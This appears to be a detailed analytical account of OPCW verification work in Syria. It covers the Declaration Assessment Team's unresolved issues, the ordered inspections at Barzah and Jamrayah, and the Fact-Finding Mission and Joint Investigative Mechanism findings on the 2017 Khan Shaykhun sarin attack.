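The number of open issues barely changed in eight years, because the team opened new ones about as fast as it closed others. It closed three around the twenty-third round, in the autumn of 2020. It closed another three between mid-2022 and July 2024, and opened two in July 2024. On 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that 19 of 26 issues remained unresolved, as UNifeed's *UN / Syria Chemical Weapons* (2024) recorded.

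A count of issues treats a missing shipment of nerve agent and a row of empty cylinders alike, so Syria's admissions are a better measure of what the team achieved. The OPCW credits its work with getting Syria to declare or acknowledge:

- another production facility and four more research and development facilities
- research on five undeclared chemical warfare agents
- several thousand undeclared munitions
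- significant amounts of undeclared agents
- large quantities of precursors and munitions that Syria said it had used up in tests

The team also found undeclared equipment and other items between 2015 and 2021, and verified their destruction. An oversight could explain an undeclared laboratory more easily than several thousand undeclared munitions. Throughout, the Secretariat still judged that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. This meant that Syria had failed to account for its programme. It left open the possibility that Syria still had usable weapons, but did not prove it.

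### The plant that Syria said it had never used

One dispute was over whether a production facility that Syria had itself declared was ever used to make chemical weapons. Syrian officials maintained that it was not, according to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab politics.

Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü as Director-General, told the Security Council in December 2020 that the team had reviewed everything it had gathered since 2014, including samples. He said the evidence indicated that someone had produced nerve agents at the plant, put them into weapons there, or both. The Secretariat asked Syria to declare the exact types and quantities of the agents.

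An honest answer would have been awkward for Syria because admitting production would have meant explaining what had happened to the agent. Any quantity it could not show it had destroyed or used would have become another unexplained stock. If Syria kept denying production, the only consequence was that the issue would stay open.

Syria kept to its denial. In September 2021 the OPCW repeated that Syria must declare everything it had made or put into weapons at the site. In mid-2022 the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the Secretariat was still waiting (United Nations, *Syria's Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme Remains Incomplete, Delegates Tell Security Council*, 2022). The Director-General's June 2024 report, which Guterres passed on to the Security Council in *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024), no longer discussed the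 plant separately. It gave only the overall judgment that the declaration was incomplete, with no sign that Syria had changed its account.

New evidence could restart the process. In late 2020 the team took samples from several large containers at another site, and the laboratories found a chemical warfare agent whose production Syria had not declared. Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021) reported that the Secretariat considered Syria's explanation insufficient and opened a new issue. The agent's presence suggested that Syria might have left production activities out of its declaration.

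### Weapons that Syria said it no longer had

Syria said it had used up some of its missing weapons in tests or destroyed them before it joined the treaty. This was plausible, because a military programme that had run for decades would have tested munitions and scrapped old stock long before inspectors arrived. But Syria could have given the same explanation for any weapons it had hidden.

The team tried to test Syria's account through interviews, documents and site visits. By July 2016 it had verified some of that account, but not the precise quantities that Syria had destroyed or consumed. Physical remains were among the few things that could help the team verify more. In 2015 Syria and the team had agreed to leave the remnants of destroyed munitions and production equipment at their original locations, so that inspectors could examine them again when new questions arose.

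When the team returned to several of these sites in April 2019, the remnants were gone. It interviewed the senior military official in charge, who said he had ordered them taken to a nearby smelting company. The smelter had destroyed them. Syria had broken a specific agreement to preserve evidence, though this does not prove that the official wanted to conceal anything, since armies sell scrap metal for ordinary reasons. The Secretariat warned that the loss would leave less scientific material for discussing the outstanding issues, and it could only look for ways to limit the damage.

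Syria also reported that an attack in June 2021 had damaged a military facility containing a former production plant linked to a recently opened issue. The Secretariat asked for details and documents in July, August and September and received no reply. According to Syria, the same attack destroyed two chlorine cylinders that the OPCW was tracking as evidence from Douma. Inspectors had last seen them in storage about 60 kilometres away, and Syria did not have permission to move them.

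The quantities were still unresolved at the end of 2024. In January 2022 Nakamitsu had spoken of "significant quantities" of agents or precursors, and of munitions, whose fate the OPCW had not fully verified. In September 2024 the British delegate said that thousands of munitions and hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents were unaccounted for. Hundreds of tonnes would be a large amount next to the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared. But the British figures were an estimate of what Syria had failed to account for, and some of it may really have been used up in tests. Without records from the time or the original remnants, the team could not establish how much.

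### The visa dispute

From 2021 the team had trouble getting into Syria. On 30 April the Secretariat began trying to arrange the twenty-fifth round in Damascus, which it had proposed for 18 May to 1 June. Syria first answered on 16 August, offering dates in October, and the Secretariat accepted. On 3 September Syria said it had not approved visas for the whole team, and it later confirmed that it was refusing one member.

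On 20 September the Secretariat asked Syria to reconsider its refusal to admit the expert, who had been there several times in the previous seven years. Syria refused again three days later. The Secretariat replied that the law did not allow Syria to choose the OPCW's experts and that the team would not travel without all its members. It invited a Syrian delegation to The Hague for three or four days instead, but said this could not replace work in Syria.

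By mid-2022 Syria was demanding that the team's lead technical expert stay away as a condition for the next round of consultations. It made the same demand when the Secretariat proposed a smaller meeting in Beirut. The two sides exchanged letters instead, though Syria's foreign minister conceded in a letter of 31 May 2022 that correspondence could not replace consultations. Some team members later collected samples during a limited visit. The full team returned for the twenty-fifth round from 30 October to 5 November 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years, according to the United Nations.

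The Secretariat could have sent the other experts in 2021. It would probably have collected more evidence, but Syria would have learned that it could remove whichever expert asked the hardest questions. Refusing to go protected the team's independence, but it also gave Syria a long break from inspections, which may have suited it just as well. The refusal was the strongest response the Secretariat had, but it did Syria little immediate harm.

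Smaller delays also accumulated. Syria ignored visa requests for the next officer at the OPCW's command post in Damascus, so the post had no OPCW staff from 11 August to 1 September 2021, the second such gap that year. Syria had agreed to extend the arrangement supporting OPCW operations in the country by only three months at a time, which made planning difficult. Pandemic travel restrictions also caused some of the delays.

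The pattern returned in 2024, when Syria rejected two sets of dates that the OPCW proposed for the twenty-eighth round, and the Secretariat decided to send a smaller team that could not visit any sites. Russia's delegate complained that the Director-General had devoted three paragraphs of his report to one team member's visa problem, which Syria had since resolved.

### What the Secretariat could do about it

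The Secretariat's main tool was publicity. Every month, the Director-General reported to the Executive Council and, through the UN Secretary-General, to the Security Council, listing the requests that Syria had ignored. These reports made it hard for Syria to present delay as full cooperation. But after more than 100 of them, another was unlikely to embarrass the Syrian government.

The Secretariat could also open new issues. The team found unexpected chemicals in samples taken at two declared sites in 2020 and 2023, and it shared the results with Syria in February 2021 and October 2023. Three rounds of consultations followed, but Syria gave no adequate explanation. On 11 June 2024 the Secretariat gave Syria until 21 June to provide one and warned that it might otherwise open further issues. Syria answered on the last day, but the Secretariat found the answer insufficient and opened two issues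 in July, bringing the total to 26. Japan's delegate said they involved undeclared work with nitrogen mustards, which are blistering agents, and traces of a nerve agent at a production facility.

A new issue made the question about Syria's declaration more specific, but it put no more pressure on Syria than earlier issues had. Only governments could apply stronger pressure. After an investigation blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks, the Council set Syria a 90-day deadline in 2020, and the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW in 2021. Syria still had not resolved its outstanding issues when Assad fell.

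### The case that Syria and Russia made

Syria and its allies argued that the inquiry ignored the facts, because the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of the declared stockpile. Syria's delegate told the Security Council in December 2020 that the United States was turning a technical organisation into a political weapon. But the OPCW's confirmation covered only what Syria had declared, and the team was asking whether that declaration was complete. Jakob points out in *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria* that chemical attacks had also continued.

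Russia's delegate accused the Secretariat of a double standard. He said that many states had made mistakes in their first declarations, but none had faced criticism like this. He claimed that the OPCW overlooked 200 tonnes of missing precursors in Libya while pressing Syria to explain tiny amounts of chemicals. He also quoted an unnamed former Secretariat team leader, who had described the organisation's approach as "Keep the file open" and "Keep pressure on". The objection about tiny amounts has some merit for individual samples, since a trace may have an innocent explanation, but it doesn't apply to the unexplained munitions or to the production facility that Syria admitted only after the team's work.

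Both governments also pointed to how much Syria had cooperated. In September 2024 Russia counted 150 technical meetings, 45 site visits, 180 samples and 350 documents over ten years. Three months later its delegate complained that Syria's efforts were "always insufficient for the West", according to the United Nations' summary. The OPCW says it held more than 150 meetings, made more than 40 visits, and collected more than 160 samples and 100 documents. These figures are close to Russia's except for the documents, where the OPCW may have counted only the relevant ones or counted at an earlier date. The totals show that Syria took part in the process, but not whether it answered the OPCW's questions.

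Syria had a more specific complaint about the new issues of 2024. Its delegate said the team had taken two months to assess Syria's information and then allowed three days for comments. If so, that was poor procedure, but Syria had known about some of these sample results for more than three years.

Western delegates gave too little attention to the charge that the inquiry could never end. If Syria really had used up a batch of shells in tests in the 1990s and kept no records, it could have amended its declaration, but the team could not have verified the number of shells, and the issue might have stayed open indefinitely. The British delegate replied in 2020 that the three recent closures proved the issues were "eminently capable of resolution", but they proved it only for those three. The best answer to the charge is Syria's own conduct, because a government with nothing to hide would have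 had good reason to keep the remnants, produce its senior officials and let the lead expert in.

Al-Bab (2025) accepts that some of the original omissions may have been unintentional, but says that suspicions of deliberate concealment grew over time. That seems a fair reading of the record. Several states that did not share the American view also wanted the talks to continue. In 2024 Algeria, speaking for itself, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone, urged both sides to keep working to close the file permanently.

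### What patient questioning could not find

The DAT had an advantage over a challenge inspection, which has to start from a named place. The team could start from a discrepancy, such as a sample containing an agent that Syria had not declared, and pursue it without knowing where any weapons were. It could also return to the same question for years, whereas a challenge inspection normally ends within days.

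The team could not make surprise visits. The two sides negotiated the dates of each visit, sometimes for months, and Syria knew in advance what the team wanted to discuss. Officials therefore had plenty of time to move documents and munitions.

The method also let Syria limit what it disclosed. A US delegate said in 2022 that Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, and only after the OPCW had pointed out discrepancies. If that is right, Syria was admitting little more than what the evidence had already made hard to deny. Each amendment in that case confirmed that the team had been right to ask, but did not show how much remained undeclared. If Syria had kept weapons at a place that no document mentioned and no inspector had visited, the team would have had no contradiction to pursue.

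The Secretariat passed the 19 open issues to a new Office of Special Missions on 1 June 2025 (OPCW, 2025). In May 2026, with help from the new Syrian authorities, OPCW inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at sites that Assad's government had never declared.

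## Ordered inspections at the Barzah and Jamrayah research centres

The Declaration Assessment Team had to agree the time and place of each visit with Syrian officials. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council took a more forceful approach, the closest Syria came to facing a challenge inspection. It ordered inspections twice a year at two research centres near Damascus, Barzah and Jamrayah, and told Syria to cooperate fully.

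Both sites belong to the Scientific Studies and Research Centre (SSRC), a government agency. The US Treasury, which Greengarden quotes, holds the SSRC responsible for developing and producing "non-conventional weapons" and the means to deliver them. After American missiles hit Barzah in April 2018, scientists there told reporters that they had worked on medicines, including an anti-venom. These descriptions could both be true, since such an institute can do civilian and military chemistry in neighbouring laboratories. Syria had declared additional SSRC laboratories by late 2017, but Hart and Trapp reported the following spring that the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team was still trying to establish the agency's full role in the weapons programme.

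### What the Council ordered

The decision, EC-83/DEC.5, came after the Joint Investigative Mechanism found that Syrian forces had used toxic chemicals in three attacks. It gave inspectors "full and unfettered access" to every building at Barzah and Jamrayah and every room inside, and required them to take samples. The Secretariat would choose the dates, and the inspections would continue until the Council decided to end them. As in 2013, the Council said the decision set no precedent.

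Like a challenge inspection, the Council's order sent inspectors to named sites whether or not the government there wanted them. One member can start a challenge inspection, whereas the order needed a two-thirds majority of the Council. But the order did not require any government to make a formal accusation on its own, submit its evidence to Syria or risk a finding that it had abused its rights. It also allowed repeated visits, which suited a research institute whose work could change from month to month.

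The order was weaker on timing. The Council told Syria to facilitate the inspections "promptly" but set no deadline, and it did not provide for inspectors to watch the exits while they waited. It had also named both sites in advance, so Syria knew on 11 November 2016 where the inspectors would go, 107 days before they began work.

The same decision ordered inspections at the sites that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had linked to preparing, storing, delivering and using the chemicals in the attacks. These were to begin "as soon as security conditions permit", a limit the Council did not place on inspections of the research centres. Security did not permit them in March 2017, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Executive Council Decision EC-83/DEC.5* (2017). The Secretariat had begun planning them by July 2020, but four years later it was still assessing the security conditions.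 The Council's order therefore got inspectors into the research centres but not the sites most directly connected to the attacks.

### The first visit

In the OPCW's *First Inspections at the Barzah and Jamrayah Syrian Scientific Studies and Research* (2017), the Director-General reports that the Secretariat notified Syria on 19 January 2017 that a team expected to reach Damascus on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement because of security concerns. It later said the inspection could go ahead. The team travelled on 25 February and inspected the two sites from 26 February to 5 March.

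Greengarden counts 38 days of warning. That is correct if the team started at Barzah on 26 February, but the Director-General did not say which centre it visited first, so the wait at Barzah may have been up to a week longer. Syria caused only part of the wait. The Secretariat had planned to give ten days' notice, and the postponement added about four weeks, some of which may have been spent rearranging the trip after Syria dropped its objection. Under the treaty's challenge procedure, Syria could have learned the location as little as 12 hours before the inspectors landed, and it would have had to let them into the site, even an undeclared one, within 108 hours of their landing.

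The team treated this round mainly as a survey. It first agreed with Syrian officials on how to protect sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons, much as inspectors do under managed access. The Director-General wrote that these arrangements did not impair the access the inspectors needed. Staff at each centre then briefed the team with maps, aerial photographs and a list of the buildings and the work done in each. The inspectors toured the whole site before choosing which buildings, structures and areas to examine, and they went into every room in the ones they chose.

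The inspectors did not inspect every area, and the Director-General did not say which areas they left out or why. He reported that Syria had opened every area they selected, although Greengarden suggests that they were unable to get the full access the Council had ordered. They probably ran out of time, since they had eight days to make a first survey of two research complexes. Their findings still apply only to the buildings they entered.

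The inspectors took four samples, two at each centre, from spots they picked themselves. Two laboratories found no scheduled chemicals in the samples. The inspectors also saw no activity that conflicted with Syria's obligations under the treaty.

### How much a clean result could show

A clean result is weak evidence of innocence if a guilty government would probably have obtained one too. Suppose a laboratory had once handled a nerve agent and, after a clean-up, one in ten of the spots an inspector might sample still carried a trace. Two random samples would both miss it 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). After two clean samples, someone who had thought it 50 per cent likely that the laboratory had handled the agent should lower that estimate only to about 45 per cent (0.81 ÷ 1.81).

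The one-in-ten figure is invented, and trained inspectors do better than chance because they know where residues collect. But the laboratory's chemists know this too, and could clean those places first in five weeks. They could also remove documents, computers and small equipment, and agree on what to tell the inspectors. A production line would have been much harder to hide, so the 2017 result is reasonable evidence that nobody was running a nerve agent plant in the buildings the team entered. It is much weaker evidence against small-scale research, particularly research that had already stopped.

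The laboratory result shows almost nothing about chlorine, because chlorine is not a scheduled chemical. Inspectors might have noticed a room full of cylinders, but Syria had ample time to move them. Greengarden sees a "high-likelihood" that Barzah stored chlorine or another unlisted chemical, mainly because chlorine is used to make medicines and was often used in Syrian attacks. That evidence makes chlorine at Barzah possible but not likely, and its presence would not show what anyone there intended to do with it.

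Repeated visits make detection more likely. If inspectors took two random samples in each of six rounds, the chance of missing the same trace every time would fall to about 28 per cent, provided that nobody cleaned up further between rounds. The survey also gave the Secretariat a record of each site that it could use to identify later changes. A government that expects inspectors twice a year would find it awkward to use the same laboratories for weapons work, although it could move the work to a site the Council had not named.

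### Later rounds and two unexplained chemicals

The Secretariat had completed six rounds by November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Executive Council Decision EC-83/DEC.5* (2020). Inspectors returned to Barzah in September 2022, according to the Director-General's June 2024 report, which Guterres sent to the Security Council. The table combines the results in these reports with Greengarden's account of the second round.

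| Inspection | Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February to 5 March 2017 | No scheduled chemicals in four samples; no activity contrary to the treaty | None needed |
| November 2017 | No scheduled chemicals; no activity contrary to the treaty | None needed |
| November 2018 | A Schedule 2 chemical in a sample from Barzah | Still unexplained in June 2024 |
| 6 to 11 November 2019 | No reported inconsistencies; building work at both centres | Syria had announced the building work beforehand |
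| September 2022 | A dual-use chemical at Barzah | Origin and use still unexplained in June 2024 |

The chemical from 2018 falls under entry 2.B.04 of the treaty's schedules, a broad family of phosphorus compounds that includes ingredients of sarin and substances left when sarin breaks down, but also an industrial flame retardant. The Director-General's reports of 2020 and 2024 give only the category, so outsiders cannot tell from them how suspicious the find was. Schedule 2 chemicals have lawful uses, and a trace in a research laboratory does not prove weapons work, but the SSRC's history gave the Secretariat good reason to ask where the chemical came from.

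The Director-General listed six diplomatic notes on the subject between November 2019 and June 2020, three from Syria and three from the Secretariat. Syria answered two of the Secretariat's notes within three weeks each, while the Secretariat took between five and 15 weeks to respond to Syria's, so the slow correspondence in this period was not mainly Syria's fault. The Director-General did not publish Syria's explanation, but he wrote in July 2020 that Syria had yet to provide enough technical information for the OPCW to close the issue. In June 2024, more than five years after inspectors took the sample, the Secretariat had received nothing new that might resolve it.

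Advance warning weakens a clean result more than a positive one. The chemical's presence despite the warning might suggest that Syria did not consider it incriminating, but Syria should then have been able to explain it. The find also came after two clean rounds at the same centre. Either someone had brought the chemical to Barzah since November 2017, or the earlier samples had missed it, which is possible because a few samples can rule out little.

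The dual-use chemical found in 2022 raised a similar problem. Because it had both civilian and military applications, the Secretariat needed to know where it had come from and what the centre used it for. By June 2024 Syria had not given a satisfactory answer to either question. The inspectors had the right to enter every room, but like the Declaration Assessment Team, they depended on the Syrian authorities for the history of what they found.

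The programme's later record is patchy. In July 2020 the Secretariat was still planning both of that year's rounds, depending on the course of the pandemic. In June 2024 it was planning that year's rounds and intended to raise the two chemicals again at the next inspection. The Director-General did not mention either centre in his progress report of May 2026. By then, the OPCW's teams were working with Syria's new authorities at many other sites.

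The Council's order nevertheless appears to remain in force. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Syrian human rights advocate Abdulghany describes four decisions that the Council took on 9 July 2026. One restored Syria's suspended rights in the OPCW, and the others dealt with destroying weapons and monitoring storage sites. By his account, none ended the inspections at Barzah and Jamrayah.

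### The air bases that inspectors did not reach

In July 2020 the Council also ordered twice-yearly inspections at two air bases linked to chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 (EC-94/DEC.2, paragraph 8). An OPCW investigation had blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks. An air base was in some ways a more promising target than a research institute, because it might hold munitions, loading equipment and flight records connected with a particular attack.

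No inspection under that paragraph had taken place by May 2026. In June 2024 the Director-General reported that the Secretariat was monitoring security and would inform Syria when it was ready to send a team. Assad's government therefore did not have to refuse an inspection. Almost two years later, under a different Syrian government, the Secretariat was still waiting for "favourable security conditions". The Director-General did not say in either report what made the bases unsafe.

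Danger across Syria cannot explain the entire delay, because the Declaration Assessment Team visited three former weapons sites in May 2024 and other OPCW teams visited more than 20 locations after March 2025. Threats in the region forced OPCW staff to leave the country on 17 March 2026, but they were working there again by early May. The air bases may have had specific dangers. The Secretariat may also have given priority to other work, since the same voluntary trust fund was meant to pay for the air base inspections, the visits to the research centres and the teams investigating Syria's declaration and the attacks. However, the Director-General did not give money as a reason.

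Some evidence has probably been lost during the delay. The Council issued its order more than three years after the Ltamenah attacks, and by May 2026 more than nine years had passed since them. Chlorine would leave little for a laboratory to identify after so long. Nerve agent residues can last for years in sheltered places, but inspectors who reach the bases now may learn more from surviving records and the people who served there.

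## The Fact-Finding Mission and the attack on Khan Shaykhun

The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) investigated reported attacks to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, whereas inspectors at Barzah and Jamrayah looked for signs of weapons work. In the spring of 2014, while ships were still carrying Syria's declared chemicals abroad, allegations of chlorine attacks were coming from Hama, Idlib and the countryside around Damascus, mostly from places the government did not control. On 29 April Director-General Üzümcü told the Executive Council that he was creating the FFM. The OPCW (2014) announced that the Syrian government had agreed to accept the mission and that the delegations that spoke had fully supported it.

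### Why nobody used the treaty's own procedure

Part XI of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out how to investigate alleged use of chemical weapons. A member can start an investigation by requesting a challenge inspection under Article IX, or by asking for assistance under Article X if it believes someone has used chemical weapons against it. Inspectors then have a right of access to any area the attack may have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. They must submit their final report within 30 days of their return and include anything they learn that might help identify the origin of the weapons, such as impurities in the samples.

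However, someone has to make the request, and nobody did. The Syrian government had little reason to ask for assistance, since it told the mission that its own enquiries had found no reports of victims in hospital. Those enquiries left out the field hospitals in rebel areas, where victims would have gone. Any other government would have had to accuse Syria formally under Article IX.

Üzümcü instead used his general authority to uphold the treaty's object and purpose, as he had for the Declaration Assessment Team. According to the mission's first summary report, which the OPCW (2014) published in June, he also relied on the Executive Council's decisions on Syria, Security Council resolution 2118 and Syria's consent, which Syria and the OPCW recorded in an exchange of letters in May. The Executive Council endorsed the mission's continuation in February 2015.

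On paper, the terms of reference, which the OPCW (2015) later published, gave the team much the same access as Part XI. But the team and the government had to agree on the dates of site visits, and the mission was not to say who was responsible for an attack.

### The road to Kafr Zita

The team planned to begin on 22 May 2014 with Harasta, a town near Damascus. After new allegations from Kafr Zita, in Hama province, it decided to go there instead, because fresh evidence of chlorine is much easier to find than old evidence. The government and the opposition both promised in writing to cease fire on 27 May.

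That morning a Syrian escort led the convoy to the edge of opposition territory and left it there. About a kilometre before the convoy was to meet the opposition, a roadside bomb badly damaged the lead vehicle. Gunmen then fired on the convoy as it retreated and held some of the team until the opposition group that had arranged the visit secured their release. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the team never reached Kafr Zita.

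A formal investigation under Part XI would have had to use the same road. The treaty obliges a government to admit inspectors, but this helps little where the government does not control the territory. The mission came to rely heavily on witnesses who could leave the area and on evidence that others had collected.

### How the mission weighs evidence

The team first reviews public information to decide whether an allegation is credible enough to investigate. The OPCW (2017) report on Khan Shaykhun, published on 29 June, describes the later steps in detail. The team followed the OPCW's manuals for investigations of alleged use, so it used the working methods of the treaty's procedure without its legal basis.

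Interviewers let witnesses tell their story freely before asking follow-up questions. They record each interview and identify the witness by number. The team's medical experts compare the symptoms with hospital records and ask whether the suspected chemical could have caused them, whether the timing fits and whether there is another likely explanation. The OPCW's own laboratory splits most samples and sends the parts to two designated laboratories, which are outside institutions the OPCW has approved. Where they can, the experts also examine the remains of munitions. They use news reports and social media mainly to find leads.

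The team then sorts the evidence into three classes:

- **Primary:** first-hand testimony, and blood or tissue samples taken in the team's presence and kept in its custody.
- **Secondary:** documents, photographs and recordings from witnesses, and samples that other people collected, if testimony and pictures support them.
- **Tertiary:** poorly documented samples, uncorroborated testimony, open sources and information from governments.

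This ranking is generous in giving testimony as much weight as a blood sample drawn in front of an inspector. At Khan Shaykhun, the team found many of its witnesses through Syrian aid and rescue groups that worked in opposition areas. To compensate, the inspectors interviewed 34 people, more than they would normally expect for such a mission, and compared their accounts.

### From "lends credence" to "reasonable grounds"

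The mission began without a fixed standard of proof. In June 2014, after the failed trip to Kafr Zita, it said only that the available information "lends credence to the view" that someone had used chemicals such as chlorine systematically. Three years later it was far more definite about Khan Shaykhun, concluding that the release could "only be determined as the use of sarin, as a chemical weapon".

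The mission's next finding was weaker. It concerned Ltamenah, where sarin had also been reported on 30 March 2017, five days before the Khan Shaykhun attack. Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017) that the mission could not establish with absolute certainty that sarin was used there but had found it "more than likely". In later reports the mission asked whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that a chemical had been used as a weapon. This test is easier to apply consistently, but it is a lower standard than a criminal court's, so the mission's positive findings are not all equally certain.

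By April 2024 the mission had issued 21 reports on 74 alleged attacks, according to the OPCW. It found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 20 of those cases: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. The published total does not separate confirmed use from likely use.

The other 54 cases may include real attacks. In some, the mission found no reasonable grounds to believe that an attack had taken place, as with an incident in Al-Yarmouk in October 2017 that the Syrian government had reported. But chlorine disperses quickly, and a team that arrives late or not at all may be unable to tell whether an attack took place.

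The Office of Special Missions has continued the work since Assad's fall. Unrest in the region forced it to postpone the interviews and field visits it had planned for February to April 2026. In May the OPCW expected them to begin in June, and the new Syrian authorities were willing to help it reach witnesses and sites.

### The first days after Khan Shaykhun

In April 2017, armed opposition groups held Khan Shaykhun, a town in southern Idlib. Between 6.30 and 7 a.m. on 4 April, people there began to collapse with pinpoint pupils, convulsions and difficulty breathing. Many had no visible injuries. The mission later estimated that about 100 people had died and that at least 200 others had survived acute exposure.

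The mission learned of the attack the same morning. Two inspectors left The Hague the next day for a neighbouring country, where some of the victims had been taken for treatment. They were diverted on the way to attend the autopsies of three people who had died there. Four more inspectors followed, and on 8 April the team visited three hospitals, though many patients had already gone home. Speed mattered because the body gradually breaks down the chemicals that reveal exposure to a nerve agent.

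Governments acted without waiting for the results. According to SIPRI, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Syria's Shayrat air base three days after the attack, and Syria, backed by Russia and Iran, denied using chemical weapons. On 12 April Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that called on Syria to cooperate with investigations, according to Al-Bab's *Syria and chemical weapons*. The OPCW received the first laboratory results from the autopsies the same day.

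The team never went to Khan Shaykhun. It did not have permission when it first deployed, and the town was in a war zone. Üzümcü later ruled out a visit because the danger "far outweighed" the value of any further corroboration. He also pointed out that nobody disputed the use of sarin or a similar substance, since the Syrian government had itself supplied evidence of its use.

### What the samples showed

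| Source of the samples | What the team received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autopsies attended by the team | Blood and tissue from three people | All three exposed to sarin or a sarin-like substance |
| Survivors, with the team present | Blood from 11 people | Eight exposed |
| Idlib Health Directorate, outside government control | Blood from seven people | All seven exposed |
| Syrian American Medical Society, an aid group | Blood from seven people | Four exposed, three inconclusive |
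| Syrian Civil Defence, the rescue group known as the White Helmets | Soil, rock, plants, clothing, two dead birds and goat hair | Sarin in soil from the crater and several other samples |
| Syrian government | Soil, metal and other items | Sarin in soil and metal from the crater |

The blood samples in the first two rows are the strongest evidence. Inspectors watched medical staff take them and kept them in OPCW custody until they reached the laboratory, so no rescue group or government could have swapped them. Two designated laboratories agreed that the samples showed exposure to a nerve agent in 11 people, three of whom had died.

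The tests could not show where the victims had been exposed, so the team needed testimony and records. It interviewed three of the seven hospital patients who had tested positive, and other witnesses confirmed that they had been at the scene. Records from Idlib included the names of two of the three people whose autopsies the team had attended.

The team also found a way to check blood samples it had not seen taken. Two names appeared both on samples from the Syrian medical groups and on samples taken in the team's presence. DNA tests showed that the blood came from the same two people, and all four samples were positive. This confirmed one sample from each group and made the others more credible, though it could not prove that nobody had tampered with them. Counting each person once, the mission concluded that 20 people had certainly or very probably been exposed.

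The blood tests could not always distinguish sarin from a close chemical relative, so the mission wrote "sarin or a sarin-like substance". The soil confirmed that it was sarin, because it contained the chemical itself and by-products of its manufacture. But inspectors had not collected any of the soil themselves. The White Helmets' samples reached them nine days after the attack, and the government's after more than two months. The government said an unnamed volunteer in the town had given it its samples. Government scientists at the Barzah research centre found sarin in those samples before handing them over, and the OPCW's own laboratory found it too.

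The mission could not establish how the sarin was released, but it concluded that someone had used it as a weapon. It based this conclusion on the number of victims, the terrain, the weather and the likely point of release, a crater in a road in the north of the town. The conclusion is less secure than the medical findings, because an air strike on a hidden store of sarin might also have poisoned many people. One of the two witnesses presented by the Syrian government described a cloud rising above a "chemical warehouse".

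### How the JIM reached its conclusion on responsibility

The FFM's report allowed the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to look for those responsible. In the *Seventh report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons-United Nations* (2017), published in October, the JIM's three leaders said they were "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible. They had considered eight explanations and examined three closely: a bomb dropped from an aircraft, a device exploded on the ground to frame the government, and an air strike on a chemical store.

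The explanation that an airstrike had hit a chemical store fitted the evidence worst. The investigators identified a damaged house that an armed group had reportedly used for storage, but samples the Syrian government had taken there contained no trace of sarin. Another supposed depot, on the eastern edge of town, appeared to be a building where rescuers had treated victims.

Syria suggested that the sarin came from a device on the ground, with an explosive charge of up to 10 kilograms beside a 25-litre container of sarin. Experts who studied photographs and videos said such a blast would have done much more damage, especially to a metal cabinet a few metres from the crater. They thought a heavy object containing little explosive had hit the road at high speed, which fits a chemical bomb, but they could not completely rule out other causes.

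One of the JIM's arguments against the ground device was weak. Sarin was reportedly still present at the crater ten days later, and the JIM reasoned that a bomb would have left more of it on the ground. By the JIM's own figures, a bomb holding 150 to 250 litres would deposit 10 to 15 per cent of its contents there, or 15 to 37.5 litres. The 25-litre container would leave less than the low end of that range only if the explosion sent more than 10 litres into the air. The damage around the crater is much better evidence against a ground device.

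The JIM never confirmed that an aircraft from Shayrat had bombed Khan Shaykhun. Two authenticated videos, filmed between 6.42 and 6.52 that morning, showed plumes from explosions elsewhere in the town, and an aircraft could be heard. Syrian flight logs showed that aircraft from Shayrat were flying at the time but recorded attacks on other places. One pilot said he had flown no closer than 7 to 9 kilometres from the town, while another flight map showed an aircraft about 5 kilometres away. An expert said that a bomb could reach the town from those distances, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path.

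The government's account of its flights was inconsistent. In April it said publicly that its air force had bombed the town with conventional weapons around noon. An air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

Chemical analysis linked the sarin to Syria's weapons programme. This kind of sarin is made from isopropanol and a precursor called DF, and the OPCW had kept samples of Syria's DF when it removed the stockpile in 2014. A laboratory compared five of those samples with the ones from Khan Shaykhun. All contained the same unusual impurity, which forms when hydrogen fluoride is used to make DF and remains after distillation. The Khan Shaykhun samples also contained two other groups of impurities that appear when sarin is made from DF like that in part of the Syrian stock.

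The JIM concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with DF from Syria's original stockpile. It added that the origin of this ingredient did not show who had released the sarin. The finding also raised the question of whether Syria had declared all its DF, because the OPCW had by then confirmed the destruction of all the DF that Syria had declared.

Hospital records listed admission times before the attack for 57 of 247 patients, including ten recorded as reaching a hospital 125 kilometres away by 7 a.m. The JIM suggested that poor record-keeping in the chaos might explain the discrepancies, but it did not investigate them. It should have, because it was considering whether someone had staged the attack. Even so, false admission times would not explain the nerve agent in the victims' blood or the Syrian impurities in the soil.

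The evidence as a whole makes a Syrian air attack by far the most likely explanation, but the case is circumstantial. The JIM did not identify the pilot, the aircraft or the people who gave the order.

### The argument over the chain of custody

Russia and Syria objected that the investigators had never visited the scene and had relied on samples collected by people in opposition territory. A chain of custody is meant to address this worry by recording everyone who has held a sample since its collection. Syria also claimed that someone had placed the metal fragments in the crater to make it look like the result of an air strike. Russia pressed its complaints about methods and site visits in the Security Council that autumn, while members argued over renewing the JIM's mandate. Russia eventually ended the mandate with its vetoes.

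The FFM had conceded part of the objection in its own report, which said that it could not verify the full history of any sample collected without its inspectors present. It had asked for photographs, videos and testimony to document how each sample was taken. It had also sealed and tracked the samples from the moment it received them, which protected them from later tampering but could not show what had happened to them before.

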